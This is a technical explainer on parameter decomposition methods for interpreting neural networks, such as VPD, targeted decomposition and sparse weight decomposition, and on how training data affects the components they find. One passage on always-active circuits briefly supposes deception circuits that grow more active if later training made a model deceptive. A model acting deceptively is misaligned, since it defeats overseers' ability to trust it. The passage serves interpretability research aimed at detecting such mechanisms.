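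VPD replaces the small networks with a single transformer that predicts all the causal importances together. In the language model experiment, this transformer has eight layers and takes in the activations that enter each of the model's 24 decomposed matrices, a total of 27,648 numbers per position. At each word, it can also use later words in the passage, which the language model can't. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that the transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model.

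A finished VPD decomposition therefore consists of fixed vectors, the subcomponents, and a causal importance function that predicts which of them matter on a given input. Anyone can examine the subcomponents without running the model, but getting the predictions requires running the original model on the input and passing its activations to the function. The predictions may be wrong on text unlike the training data, and checking them would require ablations on that text.

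### Why a lookup table fails the test

The requirement covers only the dataset, but it is much harder to meet than a requirement to reproduce the dataset's outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the lookup table from the first section, which has an invented component for each data point and one extra component that corrects the sum.

The problem appears even in the network y = 2x, which has a single weight, with a dataset of 1,000 different non-zero inputs. Each input gets its own invented component, which must have the weight 2 to give the right output alone. These weights add up to 2,000, so the extra component must have the weight 2 − 2,000 = −1,998 to bring the total back to the network's weight of 2.

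| What remains on for one input | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Only that input's own component | 2 | 2x, correct |
| All components | 2 | 2x, correct |
| That input's component and one other | 4 | 4x, wrong |
| All except the extra component | 2,000 | 2,000x, wrong |

The lookup table passes if the test checks only the important component alone and the sum of all components. It fails if the test can remove any combination of unneeded components. Even random masks make it fail, since they typically make the total weight wrong by several hundred. A single component with weight 2 passes every permitted ablation because it is important on every input, so there is nothing to remove.

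In a larger network, the invented components may be unrelated to the original weights, but they fail for the same reason. On every data point other than the one it was built for, each component must be harmless whether it is on, off or partly on, and nothing ensures this for weights invented to produce one particular output. This requirement prevents a decomposition from merely memorising the dataset.

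The requirement also lets analysts combine explanations. Suppose one set of components, S₁, is enough to explain the output on x₁, and another, S₂, is enough for x₂. If unneeded components are harmless, a network made from both sets should give approximately the right output on both inputs. An analyst could start with single sentences and build up to an account of, say, how the model closes brackets. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, because it withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one.

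This is an advantage over fitting outputs alone, but the argument doesn't by itself cover new inputs. A component that is harmless across billions of tokens of varied text will probably be harmless on more text of the same kind. This is the usual statistical reason for trusting a large sample, and it gets weaker as the new text becomes less like the old.

### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

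Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. In each layer, VPD split four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, 24 in total. These contain about 28 million of the parameters. Almost all the rest are in the table that converts between words and vectors, which VPD did not split.

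The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At any one position in a text, about 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero, or 2.1% of those alive.

| Layer | Subcomponents provided | Alive | Average number used per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
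| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

These counts all depend on the Pile, so a subcomponent the model needs only for a kind of text missing from the Pile would count as dead.

VPD also used far more text than the activation-based methods in the same paper. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each transcoder on 500 million tokens, while VPD used about 26 times as many. A method that works on weights can therefore use more data than one that works on activations.

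Grouping subcomponents into full parameter components also requires data. Bushnaq and colleagues count how often pairs of subcomponents are important at the same position, then merge subcomponents when doing so shortens the total description, much as in APD's description-length formula. This method misses mechanisms whose parts operate on different words. The researchers rarely used the groups in their analyses because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own.

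### Does more capacity produce more pieces?

Feature splitting is a common problem with methods such as SAEs and transcoders. With a larger dictionary, these methods often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on dictionary size. In the extreme case, the dictionary would have one entry for each training example, like the lookup table.

VPD's ablation requirement should prevent this. Suppose VPD split a mechanism that needs two subcomponents into 20 narrow ones, each suited to one kind of input. On any one input, it would mark most of them as unneeded. But the masks would often leave the unneeded ones partly on, and their outputs would add up to a vector that is too long and points in the wrong direction.

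To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. In all the runs, between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. (The 9,972 above is based on average causal importance, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.) For the transcoders, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

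They also compared the writing directions of small and large decompositions. When the transcoder dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57.0% of the features in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest runs. This is weaker evidence than the flat count, because different VPD runs tend to have low similarity in general, and a subcomponent with no close match counts as not having split.

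The flat count is good evidence that the number of pieces VPD finds doesn't simply follow the capacity it is given. All four runs used the same text, so they can't show whether the number also stays the same when the data change.

### Using more data to choose the components

Some later work deliberately relies more on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that which pieces the model uses on the activations it encounters can't be determined from the weights alone. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), links each rank-one piece to a feature of the activations, similar to an SAE feature. ASPD also trains the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD compares only the network's final output.

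Cao and colleagues tested the methods on one matrix from each of three language models. For each piece, they gave a language model four passages on which the piece was active and one that belonged to a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Gemma 2 2B matrix, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD improved when they added the loss on the matrix's own output, but still did worse than ASPD.

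This suggests VPD may be hard to scale, although the comparison covers only a few matrices and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning for each model. ASPD also achieves its scores under looser requirements. Its pieces don't have to sum to the original weights or be removable in every combination, because Cao and colleagues found that adding losses to enforce this had mixed or negative effects. ASPD therefore lacks the requirement that rules out lookup tables in VPD.

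## Would different data give different parameter components?

Different data can give different components even when the weights are identical. A network with only four weights is enough to demonstrate this.

### One matrix, three datasets

Suppose a network consists of a single linear map, the 2×2 identity matrix W = [1 0; 0 1] (the semicolon separates the rows), which returns every input unchanged. As in VPD, the goal is to write W as a sum of rank-one pieces so that the network needs as few of them as possible on each input and any combination of the others can be removed. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1).

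In the first dataset, every input is a multiple of e₁ or e₂, so the best pieces are e₁e₁ᵀ = [1 0; 0 0] and e₂e₂ᵀ = [0 0; 0 1]. On the input (3, 0), the second piece outputs zero whatever its mask, so the network needs only the first.

In the second dataset, every input is a multiple of (1, 1). The network would need both of those pieces for every input, but the matrix ½[1 1; 1 1] alone returns each of these inputs unchanged. The remainder, ½[1 −1; −1 1], outputs zero on all of them, so the network never needs it.

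In the third dataset, the inputs point in many directions. A rank-one piece can only produce output along one direction, so nearly every input needs two pieces, and no split is better than any other.

| Inputs | Pieces needed with e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ | Pieces needed with ½[1 1; 1 1] and the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of e₁ or e₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Multiples of (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Many directions | 2 | 2 |

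The best split also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose 50% of inputs lie along e₁, 20% along e₂ and 30% along (1, 1). With e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, the network needs 1.3 pieces on average. With [1 −1; 0 0] and [0 1; 0 1], it needs only 1.2, because only the inputs along e₂ need both pieces. If the shares of e₂ and (1, 1) were swapped, the first split would need fewer pieces on average.

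The second dataset doesn't even fully determine the piece that the network uses. The matrix [1 0; 1 0] also returns (1, 1) unchanged, and its remainder also outputs zero on that input. The two candidates differ only on inputs outside the dataset, such as (1, 0), where [1 0; 1 0] outputs (1, 1) and the other outputs (½, ½).

A linear map is an extreme case. When a nonlinearity follows the matrix, some weights can have no effect on a given input's output, for example because the input switches a neuron off. Even inputs in many directions may then favour one split over the others.

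The same dependence on data appears in a trained toy network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) re-examined the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions and has an extra identity matrix. SPD had split this matrix into two subcomponents. When they targeted only the mechanisms that process the second feature, they got a single subcomponent for the matrix, and it maps that feature's direction to itself. When they targeted the mechanisms for three of the features, they recovered the complete rank-two matrix.

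They also ran the original SPD algorithm with the second feature as the only input. In the matrix that compresses the features, the subcomponents matched the network only in the weights applied to the second feature. Their other weights took arbitrary values because the data never activated them.

### Mechanisms that the network rarely uses

Rarity alone doesn't make parameter decomposition sacrifice a mechanism to describe common ones better, even though the method minimises an average over the data. Suppose the network needs a subcomponent on a share f of tokens. Marking it as important on those tokens adds f times a constant to the loss, because VPD penalises causal importance. Marking it as unimportant lets the masks remove it, which raises the output error on those tokens by some amount d and so adds roughly f × d to the loss. When the two are compared, f cancels, so keeping the subcomponent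 gives a lower loss whenever d is larger than the constant.

The settings that Bushnaq and colleagues report give an estimate for this constant of about 0.0003 when the network needs a subcomponent once in a batch of 32,768 tokens, and about 0.0017 when it needs one on every token. The difference comes from VPD's frequency penalty. The error d is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. At the end of training, random masks caused an average KL divergence of 0.24. For a rare mechanism with a clear effect on the output, the reduction in error would therefore easily outweigh the penalty.

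In practice, rarely used mechanisms are harder to learn and to notice. If the network uses a mechanism once in ten million tokens, VPD's 13 billion tokens of training text contain about 1,300 examples of it, or one every 300 batches. VPD must learn both the subcomponent and when it matters from these examples. Even if training succeeds, the subcomponent's average causal importance would be at most one in ten million, which is below Bushnaq and colleagues' threshold of one in a million, so they would count it as dead.

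The threshold is on average importance because subcomponents often have very small, meaningless causal importances, which make it hard to set a cutoff by counting uses. The averages usually show a sharp gap between subcomponents in use and the rest. A very rare mechanism could have an average low enough to be counted as unused.

VPD seems to have isolated a fairly rare ability, predicting German text. In *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (Bushnaq, 2026), adjusting a single number, the strength of one German-related subcomponent, destroyed the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German. German is uncommon in the mostly English Pile, but almost certainly far more common than one token in a million, so this result doesn't show what happens near the threshold.

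If no input in the data uses a mechanism, f is zero and both penalties vanish, so the only constraint on that mechanism is that the components must sum to the original weights. Suppose W is the 3×3 identity matrix and every input is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). One rank-one component handles all the inputs, and the remainder has rank two. That remainder can be split into two rank-one components in infinitely many ways, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

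### Decomposing a network for chosen inputs

An analyst may want to restrict the data. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to a subset of the data to answer narrow questions with less compute, and note that this would not find all the model's subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed this idea into a method called targeted parameter decomposition.

Running VPD on the chosen inputs alone would be simplest, but the components would then be arbitrary along every direction that these inputs don't reach, and removing one could have unpredictable effects on other text.

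Targeted parameter decomposition therefore trains simultaneously on the target inputs and on ordinary text from the model's training distribution. It also gives each weight matrix a catch-all component, like VPD's delta component except that the network may rely on it for ordinary text.

On target inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on. The penalty on causal importance applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of input, but never to the catch-all. Mechanisms that only ordinary text needs therefore incur the least penalty in the catch-all. This setup also pushes the remaining subcomponents to interfere with ordinary text as little as possible.

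Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested this on the compressed computation network. With three of its 100 features as the target, they recovered exactly three mechanisms in the first matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then applied targeted decomposition to the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, using only two short prompts from common Python code as the target. The model correctly completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The targeted decomposition found 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full VPD decomposition.

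Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this gap to merging. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together on the target inputs, each at a constant strength, a single rank-one piece can replace both. The target data must therefore be varied enough to separate the mechanisms the analyst wants to study. But the data may not be the only cause of the gap, because the targeted run had no frequency penalty and used different settings from VPD's.

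The subcomponents were fairly stable when the target changed only slightly. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model separately for the numpy prompt and the pandas prompt. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 32 had a strong match in both separate runs, 18 only in the numpy run, and 19 only in the pandas run. The remaining eight had no strong match in either.

The method found more subcomponents for a broader target. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, it found 1,638, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7% as much compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey then built a model from these 1,638 subcomponents alone. Its predictions for CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model often repeated a single word, such as "the"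 in English. A decomposition for one kind of data can therefore work reasonably well on that data while omitting most of what the network needs for other data.

The clearest evidence that the surrounding data matter comes from a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its word tables. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed it twice for the numpy and pandas prompts, once with their full method and once with standard parameter decomposition on the two prompts alone. Both decompositions reproduced the model's outputs on the prompts, but removing any piece found by the standard method had heavy side effects on ordinary text.

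With the full method, the researchers could suppress one completion by removing the pieces specific to it, while changing predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. They could also make the model complete the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np" by exchanging the writing directions of two pieces, one specific to each prompt. Training doesn't optimise for this, so it is good evidence that the pieces correspond to something real in the network. However, they tried the exchange on only two pairs of pieces, and memorised phrases like these are an easy case.

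A targeted decomposition can also miss mechanisms that operate on the target data. If two mechanisms do the same job, the subcomponents need to include only one, and the other can end up in the catch-all. To look for duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each subcomponent from the full model and from a reduced model made up of only the active subcomponents. If removing a subcomponent does little harm to the full model but more to the reduced one, the catch-all probably contains a duplicate. They found preliminary signs of duplicates in the CSS decomposition but not in the 12-layer one. Full decompositions may have the same problem, since their training also rewards using as few subcomponents as possible.

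### Grouping subcomponents that work together

Data also affect how subcomponents combine into full parameter components, because Bushnaq and colleagues merge those that are often important on the same tokens. For two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, merging pays when

α < c / (1 − c) × log₂(k) / 2

Here k is the number of groups, α is the penalty on each unit of rank, as in APD, and c, which is computed from the data, is the share of one subcomponent's uses in which the network also needs the other. With 10,000 groups and α set to 20 for illustration, merging two subcomponents is worthwhile if c is above about 0.75. Two subcomponents that are needed together in 90% of their uses in computer code but in 30% in news articles would therefore form one component in an analysis of code and two in an analysis of news. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully.

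Grouping by joint importance has done well against alternatives. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten grouping criteria on 20 decompositions of toy networks whose mechanisms are known. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with the known groups, and 0 meant a match no better than chance. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity, which uses gradients to group subcomponents that affect the output in similar ways, would do best.

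Joint importance scored 0.99 and Fisher similarity −0.01. Two more elaborate gradient-based criteria reached 0.25 and 0.21. These alternatives also need data, because their gradients are computed on particular inputs. Joint importance was somewhat sensitive to rounding. It scored 0.98 when Mayner rounded causal importances above 0.1 to 1 and the rest to 0, but 0.76 with a cutoff of 0.01, Bushnaq and colleagues' default.

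The toy networks suit grouping by joint importance because their features occur independently, so pieces that keep appearing together probably belong together. Mayner also built 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, in which joint importance carried no information about the groups. Grouping by joint importance scored close to 0 on these, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36. Mayner treats this as a limited diagnostic, not a general argument for Fisher similarity, but it confirms that grouping by joint importance works only if the data contain information about the groups.

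In a follow-up on the 67-million-parameter language model, Mayner sorted the subcomponents into 1,024 groups by each criterion and measured how well a limited number of groups preserved the model's predictions. Joint importance again performed best. After the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model predicts "her". Removing the relevant groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 with joint importance, but by less than 2 with either of the two main alternatives. Removing the alternatives' groups disrupted predictions on unrelated text less, but those groups also captured much less of the behaviour.

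Mayner used only text from the Pile to measure joint importance and test the groups. This version of the Pile doesn't record which passages come from the same document, so Mayner could not fully separate the text for measuring from the text for testing. The result supports this way of grouping for text like the Pile, but doesn't show that the groups would stay the same on other text.

### Circuits that are always in use

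Parameter decomposition separates two mechanisms using inputs that need one but not the other. Critics worry that it will therefore struggle with mechanisms the network uses on nearly every token, and that these may be the most important ones. For example, circuits involved in deception might operate on one token in 10,000 of ordinary training text, but far more often if later training made the model deceptive.

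VPD's developers reply that the method can find subcomponents that are almost always in use. In the second layer of their language model, one subcomponent of the query matrix is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one subcomponent of the key matrix is important on 99.8%. The two matrices together determine how much each token attends to earlier ones, and this pair of subcomponents directs attention to the most recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to those tokens fell sharply, whereas removing any other query subcomponent changed it very little.

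This answers only part of the worry, because the two subcomponents are in different matrices, so VPD never had to separate them. The developers accept that VPD would have trouble with many circuits in one layer that are all in use on every token. They expect that it could in theory separate two circuits that are each in use on most tokens, since the correct split would still give a lower training loss.

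This incentive can become weak. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits that read from and write to different directions, and the network needs each one on a fraction f of tokens, independently of the other. With the correct split, it needs 2f pieces per token on average. If each piece instead mixes both circuits, the network needs both pieces whenever it needs either circuit, for an average of 2(2f − f²). The correct split therefore saves 2f(1 − f) pieces per token, which approaches zero as f approaches 0 or 1.

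| Share of tokens that need each circuit | Correct split | Mixed split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0398 | 0.0198 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 0.0198 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The correct split removes the same number of pieces at 1% and 99%, but that is half of the pieces at 1% and only 1% of them at 99%. A dataset with more inputs that don't need one of the circuits would make the circuits easier to separate, even with the same weights.

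The developers also make an exception for circuits that are always used together. If the strengths of two such circuits vary independently, the case resembles the identity matrix with inputs in many directions, and any split is as good as another. If their strengths instead stay in a fixed proportion, one rank-one piece can replace both. That piece describes the network well on this dataset, but would be misleading if a new input activated only one of the circuits.

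### Comparing runs on the same and different data

Telling whether new data have changed the components requires knowing how much they vary when the data stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with five different random seeds. They matched each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Compared across seeds | After training | Before training |
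|---|---|---|
| Reading directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Writing directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Groups of subcomponents scored 0.32, which is not much better. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders. Those trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, scored 0.81. Those trained only on the model's final output, which is closer to VPD's objective, scored 0.44.

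Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition and think there may be a whole space of equally faithful ones. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several reasons why two runs can differ, some of them harmless. For instance, a rank-two mechanism has no preferred split, so two runs may split it differently. Other differences are errors, caused for example by incomplete training. They compared two seeds on the numpy and pandas prompts and found stronger agreement than in the full decomposition, especially for the reading directions.

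Apparently no one has published a comparison of VPD runs on the same network with two different broad datasets, such as code and novels. Such a comparison would need the variation between seeds as its baseline. Whole subcomponents from two runs on the same text have an average similarity no higher than 0.28, so a similarity of 0.28 between runs on different datasets would not be evidence that the data had made a difference. The closest existing test, Vigouroux and Sharkey's comparison of separate and joint targets, involves only two prompts of three tokens each.

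## Can an ordinary network be split into parts with no data at all?

Several methods can decompose an ordinary network, meaning one with elementwise nonlinearities such as ReLU, using only its weights, so the result doesn't change with the dataset. But many different sets of parts add up to the same weights, so every method also needs a rule for choosing among them. Parameter decomposition uses a rule that depends on inputs. A method without data has to base its rule on the geometry of the weights or on an assumption.

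### Singular value decomposition

The simplest candidate is the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which requires the pieces to have mutually perpendicular input directions and mutually perpendicular output directions. If a matrix's singular values all differ, only one decomposition meets this requirement, so every run produces the same pieces, unlike with VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to singular value decomposition and name two differences. VPD can split a matrix into more pieces than its rank. It also looks for pieces whose weights have similar effects on the rest of the network, so it takes later nonlinearities into account.

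Singular value decomposition can't produce enough pieces for the toy superposition networks, but this limit may matter less in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They gave each MLP matrix over 3,000 subcomponents, although its rank is at most 768. But in the second layer, VPD ended up with only 15 live subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 and 97 in the other two attention matrices, and 462 in the two MLP matrices combined. Singular value decomposition gives up to 768 pieces for each of these six matrices, so here it would probably produce more pieces than VPD, many of them describing weights that the model doesn't need on the Pile.

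The requirement of perpendicular directions causes trouble even when the number of pieces is right. Suppose a matrix has two outputs, and later layers use only one of them on any given input. The first output reads from the direction (1, 0) and the second from (0.6, 0.8):

W = [1 0; 0.6 0.8]

The natural parts are the two rows, but their reading directions overlap, so singular value decomposition can't return them. The first piece it returns reads from about (0.89, 0.45) and writes equally to both outputs. The second reads from about (0.45, −0.89) and writes to them with opposite signs. The pieces add up to W exactly, but each one mixes the two computations. This problem is likely to be common in a network with superposition.

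The pieces can still be useful. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe NaNA, a method that applies singular value decomposition to MLP weights. They find that a few of the resulting pieces are enough to recover a chosen prediction. NaNA defines its pieces without data but needs an input to select among them, because it picks them by how strongly the input activates them and how much they support the predicted word.

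### Why nonlinearities bring data back

A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) has an input weight of 1 and a bias of −5. Without the weight, it would always output ReLU(−5) = 0.

If every input lies between 0 and 4, the neuron outputs 0, so the weight does nothing. If every input lies between 6 and 10, the neuron subtracts 5 from each one, and the weight is essential every time. The weight and bias are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the weight matters. The size of later weights doesn't tell us either. If the next layer multiplies this neuron's output by 1,000, that larger weight looks important in any decomposition of the next matrix, but it has no effect until some input exceeds 5.

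Smoother nonlinearities behave similarly. At −5, GELU, the function used in GPT-2's neurons, outputs about −0.0000014, which is zero for practical purposes.

Inputs can also determine how to divide the weights. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 5), with the weights (1, 1). Suppose first that a and b each range from 0 to 4. Neither can exceed 5 alone, so removing either weight would keep the neuron's output at zero, and the two weights belong in one component. Now suppose instead that the inputs (a, b) are always either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Only one weight is then needed at a time, so VPD's penalty on frequently needed subcomponents would favour splitting the weights into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Singular value decomposition returns the single piece (1, 1) in both cases, because the matrix has rank one.

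For any fixed on-off pattern of its neurons, a ReLU layer acts as a matrix plus a constant, which is easy to analyse from the weights alone. But a layer of 3,072 neurons has 2³⁰⁷² conceivable patterns, too many to analyse one by one, and finding out which ones occur in practice requires inputs. Bilinear layers avoid this difficulty because their neurons have no threshold.

Gradients can also account for nonlinearities, but computing one requires a particular input. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) learn a set of directions in weight space, a few of which should be enough to rebuild any one gradient. Each gradient describes how changing the weights would move the network's output on one sampled input towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. The method therefore needs data for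 both the input and the reference output. Chrisman and colleagues considered a reference that needs no data, a vector of equal values, but thought it would bias the method towards directions that make outputs unusually high or low. On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, they recovered the features' directions almost perfectly, although the rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%.

### Sparse factors

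Yan and colleagues replace the rule of perpendicular directions with one that favours few connections. They were partly following Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), who in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained transformers with most of their weights at zero and found circuits that people could understand. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) looks for similar sparsity in a network that already exists. It approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

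W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which is a rank-one piece like a VPD subcomponent. It reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The number of units equals the smaller dimension of the matrix, so SWD, too, can't produce more pieces than the largest possible rank.

One of the matrices that Yan and colleagues study has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. A typical piece from singular value decomposition connects to all 3,840 of them. At 50% sparsity, meaning that A and B together have half as many non-zero entries as W, an SWD unit has 1,536 connections on average, and at 75% sparsity it has 768.

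SWD has a standard version, which uses a small amount of text for calibration, and a zero-data version. If h is a vector of activations that enters the matrix, written as a row, the two versions minimise different errors:

calibrated error = average over h of ‖hW − hAB‖²

zero-data error = ‖W − AB‖²

The calibrated version is fitted to preserve the matrix's outputs on real activations, while the zero-data version is fitted to preserve the weights. Both use the same algorithm, which alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed, keeping only a set number of non-zero entries each time.

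The calibrated version needs only a summary of the activations, a table G of the average product of every pair of input coordinates. Replacing G with the identity matrix turns the calibrated error into the zero-data error. Using the zero-data version is therefore equivalent to assuming that activations are equally large in every direction and that no two coordinates are correlated. Dropping a piece because its singular value is small relies on the same kind of unstated assumption.

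The preference for sparsity is also an assumption, because sparsity depends on the coordinates. If someone rotated a matrix's output coordinates, singular value decomposition would return the same pieces, rotated. SWD would generally return different pieces, because sparse rows don't stay sparse under rotation.

### How much fidelity the zero-data version loses

Yan and colleagues compared the two versions on a single matrix, the MLP output matrix in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, at seven sparsity levels from 12.5% to 87.5%.

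The zero-data version stayed closer to the original weights throughout. At 75% sparsity, its error was 0.366 times the size of the matrix, compared with 0.415 for the calibrated version. But at high sparsity, the calibrated version raised the model's text-prediction loss by less, because it used its limited connections for directions in which activations are large. Yan and colleagues plot this gap but don't state its size.

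The calibrated factors used for most of the experiments at 75% sparsity raised the loss by only 0.0083. A factorisation can thus leave out a substantial part of a matrix with little effect on the loss on ordinary text, but the weights alone don't show which part can be left out.

Calibration also needs little text. It took 16,384 tokens for this matrix, and 2,048 tokens, a few pages, were enough at 50% sparsity for a matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and newer model. The zero-data version therefore saves little effort, but it works when no suitable text is available and doesn't tie the units to one kind of text. Yan and colleagues also suggest applying it at every step of a model's training to watch circuits form, though they have not yet done so.

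### The circuit search still uses prompts

Factorising the matrix gives 768 units but doesn't show which of them matter for a task. To find out, Yan and colleagues used four sets of prompts. In one, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and in another with a pronoun of the correct gender. They ranked the units by a gradient-based estimate of how much each one shifts the model's output towards correct answers and away from wrong ones. They then kept the highest-ranked units and fixed the others at their average activation.

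| Step | Calibrated SWD | Zero-data SWD |
|---|---|---|
| Factorising the matrix | 16,384 tokens of web text | Weights only |
| Measuring the change in prediction loss | Separate web text | Separate web text |
| Ranking the units and averaging their activations | 600 to 80,000 prompts per task | The same prompts |
| Testing the selected units | 200 to 12,240 further prompts per task | The same prompts |

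Zero-data SWD differs only in its first step. It defines its units without data but selects and checks them with data.

The units were often good enough for this search. At 37.5% sparsity, three units preserved 96% of the model's score on a task about completing code documentation. On a task that requires predicting a year later than a given one, 256 units preserved 99%. Results were weakest for gendered pronouns. These percentages compare each circuit with the model after the zero-data factors were put in, so they leave out any damage from the factorisation. Since the rest of GPT-2 was intact, a high score may also mean that the task needs little from this one matrix.

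Yan and colleagues compared the zero-data circuits only with transcoders. They tested calibrated SWD against singular value decomposition and an exact factorisation with random perpendicular writing directions. Both alternatives needed more connections than calibrated SWD for the same performance, partly because each of their pieces has 3,840 connections by design. When Yan and colleagues counted pieces instead, both did about as well as calibrated SWD in some cases, notably on the task with two names. It remains open whether zero-data SWD finds better circuits than singular value decomposition, the most obvious data-free alternative.

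The choice of matrix also made the zero-data test easier. It comes after the neurons' nonlinearity, and the model adds its output to the running total that later layers take as input. The matrix before the neurons is harder to split because the effect of one piece can depend on which others are present, as in ReLU(a + b − 5). Yan and colleagues measured this dependence in the same layer, using calibrated factors. They removed units separately and in pairs, and calculated how far the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. Among 128 of the most influential units, the difference averaged 9% of the size of a single unit's effect and reached 22% for one pair. Each unit belongs to many pairs, so even moderate interactions could add up.

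Errors also accumulate across matrices. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with calibrated factors, the model's prediction loss was 3.90. Training the non-zero entries on another 16.4 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. They did not try replacing all 48 matrices with the zero-data version, whose errors would probably accumulate faster because it fits typical activations less well.

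## How does eigendecomposition split a bilinear layer using only its weights?

Linear algebra can split each output of a bilinear layer into a sum of simple terms that is exact for every input, because the layer has no neurons that an input can switch on or off.

Sharkey (2023) proposed analysing networks this way in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Sharkey writes a layer's output as Wx multiplied, entry by entry, by a second vector m(x). In a ReLU layer, m(x) has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off, and in general finding it requires running the layer on x. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is another matrix times x, so that matrix determines m(x) for every input.

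### From the weights to an exact formula

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let wₐ and vₐ be the weights in row a of the two matrices. Neuron a outputs the product of two numbers:

g(x)ₐ = (wₐᵀx)(vₐᵀx) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x

In the rank-one matrix wₐvₐᵀ, the entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives the bilinear tensor, a three-dimensional array with entries bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ. If another matrix then mixes the neurons' outputs, one can multiply it into the tensor in advance.

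An analyst usually wants to explain an output direction u rather than a single neuron. In a digit classifier, for example, u could be the direction that gives the score for "5". The output along u is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so its matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices:

Q = Σₐ uₐ wₐvₐᵀ

output along u = xᵀQx

Only the symmetric part of this matrix affects the output. The entries at (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so replacing each with their average doesn't change the output. This discards ½(Q − Qᵀ), which contributes zero for every x. From here on, Q means the symmetric version, which is the interaction matrix for u.

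Because Q is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, each of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. This gives

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢᵀx)²

The output is a sum with one term for each eigenvector. Each term is the squared dot product of the input and the eigenvector, multiplied by the eigenvalue. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and terms with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. No term combines two eigenvectors, so each one's contribution can be read separately.

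The formula holds for every input, including random noise and inputs far larger than any in the dataset, because its derivation only rearranges multiplications and additions. VPD's ablation requirement, by contrast, covers only the inputs in a dataset.

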